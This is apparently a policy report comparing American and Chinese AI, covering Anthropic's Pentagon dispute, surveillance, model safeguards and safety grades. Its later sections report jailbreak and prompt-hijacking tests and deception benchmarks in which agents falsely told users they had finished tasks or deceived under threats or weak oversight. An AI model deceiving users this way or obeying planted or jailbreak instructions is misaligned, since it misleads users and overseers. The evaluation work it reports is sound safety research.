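Whether a slowdown is worth the deaths from delayed cures depends on how much it reduces the danger from AI. Suppose the delay caused five million deaths. It would prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed 100 million people by five percentage points. For human extinction, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the number of delayed cures cannot settle the matter. A slowdown that left the danger unchanged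 would cause deaths without preventing any. Letting doctors keep using existing AI would reduce the number of deaths a slowdown caused.

### The refusals in Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected Amodei's call within days. He dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Rendall and colleagues quote his reason for continuing: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

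China's party-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto, who quotes the newspaper, also says Xi called the plan a "Cold War playbook", but this is unconfirmed.

The Chinese objection is narrower than Trump's. Trump opposed slowing down at all, while the Global Times attacked a plan that would also keep China behind. Two months earlier, Xi had called for measures to prevent loss of control. Amodei's plan included limits on China's access to chips, and Beijing might still refuse a slowdown without them.

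## How closely AI companies are tied to the military and the state in each country

The armed forces of both countries use commercial AI models, and both governments have legal powers over the companies that make them. In the United States, the leading companies sell directly to the Pentagon. The Chinese military seems to get much of its AI through contractors, who can install an open model without asking its developer. The two countries differ most clearly in what happens when a company objects. When Anthropic refused two military uses of its models in 2026, the US government punished it, but the company could argue its case in public and sue. No leading Chinese AI company is known to have challenged its government in this way.

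There is more direct evidence of what companies did in the United States than in China. Anthropic's lawsuits put emails, contract terms and sworn statements on the public record. For China there are laws, tender notices and research papers, which show what the state may demand and what the army wants to buy, but seldom what a company did.

### American contracts and company rules

The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI that July. Anthropic's agreement runs for two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the company's two lawsuits against the government.

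Anthropic can therefore earn about $100 million a year from the agreement. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year, so the Pentagon would supply less than 0.2% of it. The share is even smaller for Google, whose parent company took in $350 billion in 2024. Neither company needs the Pentagon's money, but the Pentagon has influence over their other customers. Anthropic told the court that losing its business with defence contractors and federal agencies could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

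The companies had loosened their rules on military work before they signed:

- Google let a contract to analyse drone footage, Project Maven, lapse in 2019 after thousands of employees protested. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in February 2025.
- OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it removed those words from its policy.
- Anthropic wrote looser rules for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

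xAI has a more personal tie to the Pentagon. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel that advises on future military technology, and made xAI's owner, Elon Musk, one of its three leaders. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that three watchdog groups have sued over its closed meetings and possible conflicts of interest. The nonprofit that runs the project says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts. Still, the head of one AI company is advising the Pentagon on what it will need, and his company could later sell it those things.

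### What the American military does with the models

The Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers.

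Reports name two of these operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article, relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains what the models did. Supporting an operation could mean summarising intercepted messages or helping to choose targets, which are very different kinds of involvement for a company.

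Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. It has no technical means of enforcing its rules, which are promises in a contract. Less is public about how American forces use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so Claude's prominence may partly reflect publicity around the lawsuits.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

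In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

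Anthropic had different reasons for each ban. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to wage war without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. This objection would weaken as the models improved. It opposed surveillance because it shared Amodei's view that existing law limits it too weakly, and because it feared Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

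The Pentagon's case is that an elected government should decide how its military uses AI because the government, unlike a supplier, answers for how the army fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military can't rely on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions, but only if the military called the company for permission in real time. If his account is right, that arrangement would have worked poorly for a commander in combat.

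But the Pentagon could simply buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He called Anthropic's worries "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

He said that if the company refused, he would either declare it a danger to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it serve the military without restrictions. The second threat implied that the military could not do without Claude, even though the first implied that Claude was too risky to use.

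### The blacklisting

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.

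The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival taking over his company's customer.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. He relied on two procurement laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might tamper with its systems. The government had normally used such designations for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

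Officials did not always treat Anthropic as dangerous. On 4 March, a day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had not given it a proper chance to respond first.

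The government had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle, but by then it had conceded that Anthropic lacked the access to do so and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also found that no law let Hegseth forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

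In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, because it did not want judges managing the supply of AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September.

The vote was two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and an earlier Republican president had nominated the dissenter.

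The courts disagreed partly because the laws they applied are worded differently. The law in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority decided required no malice. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates.

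The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin thought the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority thought it was responding to the failed contract talks. Lin's explanation fits the events better. A failed negotiation is a reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies that had no part in the dispute.

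The Washington ruling could affect AI companies other than Anthropic. They all train their models and could change the next version, so the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against any of them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the government could now act more aggressively against contractors it dislikes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case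 Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

No decision on the request had been reported by the start of December, so the second designation still stood. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

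Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business. But the day before Michael's interview, it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, over 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A company this rich can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a small one that depended on defence contractors might not survive being blacklisted.

### What American law can compel

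The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It is uncertain whether the act could force a company to remove limits from an AI model, because that may amount to ordering a product the company doesn't sell. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the act against Anthropic, so the courts did not have to decide.

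Export law is the power Washington used in June 2026 to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Surveillance law matters most to ordinary foreign users. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in another country. A separate power, Section 702, has let intelligence agencies make American companies help them collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Congress passed it in 2008 and must renew it periodically. A German company that discusses its plans with an American chatbot therefore has less protection from American intelligence agencies than an American company does.

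Companies can challenge many of these demands in court, and some have won. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI, and the FBI dropped its case after finding another way to unlock the phone. But secrecy rules often prevent companies from telling customers about intelligence demands, so the public learns about only some of the disputes.

### The White House accord

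On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the administration that had blacklisted it. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

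The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It puts public pressure on the companies to supervise themselves, and a company that breaks its promises would risk angering Trump, who has shown he will punish an AI company. The accord did not settle the dispute over military use, and seven weeks later the government was still defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court.

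### What the Chinese military buys

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian companies, universities and laboratories useful to the armed forces and sharing military technology with civilian industry. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 became head of a new commission to direct it. The policy shows what Beijing wants from its technology companies, but it isn't evidence that every Chinese AI company works for the PLA.

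The PLA buys AI from private companies, much as the Pentagon does. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined notices of over 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes remained important suppliers, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract reported no state ownership, and many of these were young technology companies.

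The military ties of China's leading model developers are less clear. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. These documents show that military units wanted the models, but not that the developers agreed to help or were paid. A contractor can download DeepSeek's weights for free, install them on a military network and charge the PLA for the work.

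In 2024, researchers linked to the PLA described a military chatbot they had built on an American model, Meta's open Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. DeepSeek's presence in a tender does not by itself show that the company works for the Chinese army, just as the chatbot did not show that Meta did. However, DeepSeek would find it much harder than Meta to object to military use of its models.

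American officials claim the ties are closer than this. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The US government had restricted exports to Z.ai in January 2025, saying the company was helping to modernise the Chinese military, which Z.ai disputed. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the PLA against American targets. Alibaba denied it, and the newspaper could not verify the claim. These accusations may rest on secret intelligence, but they come from China's main competitor and the public can't check them.

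### What Beijing can compel

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about that work secret. It gives companies no clear way to refuse. It also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and Chinese officials have denied that it makes companies spy abroad. But China has no independent courts where a company could hold the agencies to those limits.

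It is unknown how often Chinese agencies apply the law to AI companies. A foreign ministry that uses a chatbot run from Beijing should assume that Chinese agencies can obtain its conversations. If it runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer receives no conversations to hand over.

The party also works inside companies. Its rules call for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and most large technology companies have one. These organisations can pass on the party's wishes and influence senior appointments, but their power varies by company and outsiders rarely see them at work. If Shih is right, officials also have people at DeepSeek's headquarters who can shut its systems down.

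State shareholdings give officials another way to influence AI companies. In 2021 a state-backed company with links to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A state fund later took a similar stake in a unit of Alibaba. City governments have invested in Z.ai. The ByteDance and Alibaba stakes seem mainly intended to control online content. Officials could probably use them to press for military work as well, but there is little public evidence that they have.

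### How the ties differ

From public documents alone, the leading American companies appear to have closer ties to their military than the leading Chinese ones do. Four of the American companies signed agreements with the Pentagon, and a court has confirmed that American forces used Claude in operations. There is no equally firm evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot AI has worked directly for the PLA. But the American ties are visible partly because journalists, courts and watchdog groups can expose them. China publishes much less, so the Chinese companies could easily have the closer ties.

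The two states also control companies in different ways. The American government mostly does so from outside, through contracts, orders and penalties. The Chinese government can use these too, but it also has Communist Party members in the workplace and sometimes a director on the board. It may seldom need to issue a formal order, because managers can learn what officials want before they make a decision. The difference may be narrowing, because when American officials threaten to ruin a supplier that criticises them, other companies also learn to guess what the government wants.

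The largest difference is how freely a company can refuse the military's terms in public. Anthropic refused, explained why, won in one court and later raised a record sum from investors. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, even though their companies were competing for the same work. A Chinese company might resist in private, by delaying or offering something less useful, but a public campaign against the PLA's terms would put its managers in serious danger.

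This freedom is an advantage of the American system, but it did not stop the Pentagon from obtaining AI. OpenAI announced its deal on the day the government cut Anthropic off, and Hegseth said other vendors had raised no objections. One company's refusal can delay a military use or draw attention to it, but preventing that use would require every capable supplier to refuse or Congress to forbid it.

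People in third countries benefit even less. Anthropic resisted its government more strongly than any other American company, but its surveillance ban protects Americans, and the rules it wrote for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations against foreigners and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

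## How each country uses AI, and how safe its models are

China's government uses AI to repress its own people far more than the US government does. The United States also uses AI for surveillance, most visibly against immigrants, but its courts and journalists can expose abuses and sometimes stop them. The safety of models differs less clearly by country. The best American companies have stronger safeguards against misuse than Chinese companies and publish more of their tests, but some American models deceive their users as often as Chinese ones do.

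### Surveillance and censorship in China

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used with a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had stopped using a smartphone. According to a government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

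The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China denies this and says the camps taught job skills and have closed.

The platform was not very advanced, and officials had to visit homes and type in much of the information themselves. Newer AI could do a lot of that work, as Amodei fears. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance tools. One user asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs.

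The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and found signs that these purchases reduced later protests. In a separate study of exports, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI bought from the United States.

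American companies have also sold surveillance technology widely. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with technology from American ones. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies had helped design and supply China's surveillance systems for decades.

Chinese censorship reaches foreigners through Chinese models, but how much depends on the language they use. In late 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the CCP's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. The US government also tries to influence what models say about politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his standard of ideological neutrality, but the order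 doesn't cover what companies offer the public.

### Surveillance by the United States

Immigration enforcement is the clearest American example. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used facial recognition to search the driving-licence photos of about a third of American adults. In 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system that helps choose whom to deport and tracks whether they leave. ICE agents also began scanning people's faces in the street with a phone app. According to a government document published by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of American citizens.

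The administration has also used technology against political speech. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that officials had violated the constitution by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech.

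American intelligence agencies have broken their own rules as well. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched messages collected under Section 702 about 278,000 times over several years, including searches for people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020. The searches did not depend on AI, but AI could now read and summarise far more of what the agencies collect.

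Both governments have used surveillance against minorities or critics. The American abuses have been much smaller, and their victims have more protection. Academics in Massachusetts, for example, sued the US government and won, which nobody in Xinjiang could have done to get the Integrated Joint Operations Platform switched off.

Foreigners abroad have less reason to see a difference between the two countries. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers, and Germany accused the agency of monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Chinese hackers have also broken into American telephone companies. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Leading in AI therefore doesn't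 ensure that a country controls who uses its models.

### Safeguards against misuse

Supporters of American leadership often cite a test from September 2025. Using a common jailbreak, CAISI got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The agency's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". His political use of the results doesn't make them wrong, but the models tested are now over a year old.

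Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers several kinds of misuse:

- **Hijacking:** Testers hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It held out longer than other open models against attacks designed specifically for it, but not as long as closed American models.
- **Cyberattacks:** The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused to help in 10 tasks that required it to write working exploits without any stated malicious purpose.
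- **Biology:** It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use in its service. It tested the American models as the public receives them, with the companies' filters on. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from criminals, who can run an open model without filters. But it doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than American companies do, because it compares an open model with closed products. An open American model run this way would also lack its developer's filters.

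In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 by telling it to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, but the test doesn't compare safeguards because the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities. The simulated network had no defenders, but anyone with the hardware can now run a model that sometimes breaks into a small, poorly protected network by itself.

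Other testers have found Chinese safeguards weak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, in areas including chemical and biological weapons. On present evidence, a leading Chinese model would be easier for a criminal to misuse than a leading American one. Much of that difference would disappear if the best American models were also open.

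### Which companies test their models and publish the results

Anthropic says that in 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results, and that none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A company may run tests and keep the results private, so this is better evidence of secrecy than of carelessness. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes no results has tested its models, and a foreign hospital that wants to use a model needs the results.

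The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports the grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies. The institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France failed.

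American companies took the first four places, but none earned a B overall. On current harms, which include performance on safety tests, user privacy and military use, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI. All three Chinese companies failed on plans for controlling very advanced AI, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The graders gave Chinese companies some credit for their country's regulations, so those companies' grades partly reflect what their government requires. A high grade for an American company depends more on choices the company could reverse. The institute notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

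China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by an industry alliance. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed earlier international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by 2025, and companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

### Deception

Safeguards restrain dishonest users, but a model can also mislead an honest one. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 477 everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and payment services. Each task put the agent under some pressure, such as a broken file or an order from an apparent superior. Another model then compared what the agent told the user with what it had done. When one agent couldn't forward a return label, it created a text file with the label's filename and told the user it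 had sent the label.

| Model | Country | Share of judged runs with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | China | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | China | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | US | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 24.8% |

The three Chinese models average 7.5% and the six American ones 11.8%, but the range within each country is much wider than the difference between the two averages.

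Some American companies' models did better in a second test. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models software projects with impossible requirements, such as proving from a few tests that a program had no defects. It counted a response as deceptive if the model recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable. Without added pressure, Claude Opus 4.8 did this 3% of the time and GPT-5.5 2.5%. The four Chinese models ranged from 36% for Qwen to 80% for Kimi, but Google's Gemini was worse than any of them at 91%. Under pressure, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 55%.

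Liu and colleagues also briefly reminded the four Chinese models to be honest and told them they could refuse unreasonable requests. The models' average rate of deception in these projects fell from 63% to 18%. Chinese developers could therefore probably close much of the gap with little effort if they made honesty a higher priority.

The results also depend heavily on the test. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks with and without an inducement to deceive, such as a threat, a reward or a lack of checks. All nine deceived more with an inducement. Claude Opus 5, which had a perfect score in AgentDecept, deceived in 83% of the long tasks with an inducement, and xAI's Grok 4.5 in almost all of them. The Chinese model GLM 5.3-Flash deceived least in coding and in reporting the results of tools, but deceived in 94% of the long tasks.

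Some people fear that a model trained to repeat the CCP's version of history will learn to deceive in other ways. None of these tests was designed to check that, but DeepSeek's low deception rate in AgentDecept is weak evidence against it. The results don't support choosing a country on the grounds that its models are more honest.

### Binding rules

China has more national rules for AI than the United States. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register the service. The official standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions it is tested on, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values", so the process restricts criticism of the Communist Party as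 well as content that could harm users.

Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Newer rules cover AI that imitates a person, and they ban AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents before those rules took effect in July 2026. Chinese officials are preparing standards for AI agents, including limits on how far an agent can act by itself.

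The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the testing process under the June 2026 executive order as voluntary and incomplete. California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require such reports within 72 hours. California also requires companion chatbots to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these rules may not last.

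Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, while American state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. But the state laws deal directly with catastrophic dangers, and China's registration system mainly checks content. None of these rules requires independent testing of a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

The Chinese rules also do little for people in other countries, because they cover only services offered to the public in China. A model that someone downloads in Nairobi falls outside them. The rules do not restrain the Chinese police either.

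### The argument from the very long run

Some supporters of American leadership care less about present abuses than about the very distant future. They ask which country would create a better civilisation if superintelligence gave it lasting control over the world, and perhaps over space. One version of the argument is utilitarian, which means that it judges a future by the welfare of everyone who lives in it. It begins by discounting three common objections to the CCP:

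- **Persecution of minorities:** It is a terrible wrong, but if trillions of people live in the future, the victims of this century will be a tiny share of them. Most later subjects of a CCP-led world might belong to its majority culture, partly because the party had forcibly assimilated the others.
- **Repression:** Rulers who know that nobody can overthrow them may have less reason to punish dissent. If tiny drones could stop any violent uprising, the party might tolerate protests.
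- **Economic stagnation:** Central planners have lacked the information that markets bring together. A superintelligence might process enough of it to avoid disasters like the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward.

Supporters of this view accept that the average person in a CCP-led future could live fairly well, but they still favour the United States because a comfortable society might be far worse than the best one possible. Over recent centuries people have come to give more weight to the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals, and future generations may discover moral mistakes that nobody notices now. Supporters think a pluralistic society is more likely to find and correct these mistakes than one in which a few party leaders make the final decisions. They cite Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but has become a liberal democracy, as evidence that the problem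 is the party's rule and not Chinese values.

The second objection is the hardest to dismiss. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because it was secure, and freedom to protest is worth less if protest can't change anything. The argument also leaves out people who value democracy or human rights for their own sake, and who therefore have a simpler reason to prefer the United States.

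Critics have questioned whether the West would remain pluralistic. Advanced AI from any country could make it efficient to run an economy with many copies of one system, all with the same values. Western groups might also use AI to form closed societies with their own, sometimes cruel, rules. One critic, who slightly preferred a future led by the CCP, pointed out that belief in eternal punishment for sinners is more common in the West.

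A survey offered in reply suggests the opposite. About 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently agreed with statements favouring endless extreme punishment, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. But the researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the original participants, many for careless or dishonest answers. Even a perfect survey of people alive today would be weak evidence about the views of their distant descendants.

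### What present conduct can predict

Governments can change a great deal within a lifetime. In 1975 Taiwan was a dictatorship under martial law, and by 1996 its people were electing their president. Until 1965, southern American states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. China went from the Cultural Revolution to market reform in little more than a decade. A forecast based on how these governments behaved at the time would soon have been wrong.

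Such changes would become rarer if, as Aschenbrenner fears, AI let a regime keep power permanently. It would then matter most who governed each country at that moment. Some people who distrust the Trump administration still prefer an American lead because they expect the next administration to be better. That hope is reasonable only if elections still decide who rules and powerful AI arrives after the next change of government.

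Institutions are better evidence of how a country will use AI than policies are, because they usually last longer. ICE's use of facial recognition could end or expand after one election, but a president would find it harder to abolish the courts and newspapers that exposed it. China has no comparable institutions outside the party's control. The risk of repression therefore supports a clear preference for an American lead over the next few years. That preference should be weaker for a lead that arrives in the 2040s, and today's conduct is almost no evidence of what a civilisation will be like thousands of years from now.

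## Whether China is racing, and whether a lead would be decisive

The usual case for racing has two factual premises: that China is racing to build AGI, and that the first country to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Neither is well established. Several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but the Chinese state has mostly focused on spreading AI through the economy. A lead could become decisive only if several uncertain things happened before the rival caught up.

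### How the idea of a race spread

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that AI might one day give whoever leads in it a lasting advantage, but he fears that Americans will start a race with China by preparing for one.

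*When the chips are down*, a 2026 study he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race to get the policies they want. One of the authors drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which takes its examples from advertisements, lobbying campaigns, policy papers and testimony to Congress:

- In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
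- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the White House's AI Action Plan, and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

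Companies have also used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites it when it asks for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used it to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though the companies' lobbying was only one possible cause.

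AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies, because it wins them government support. These examples are good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but they don't show that it is false. Transformer has its own connection to the debate, since its main funder has paid for work at research groups that, by its account, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China.

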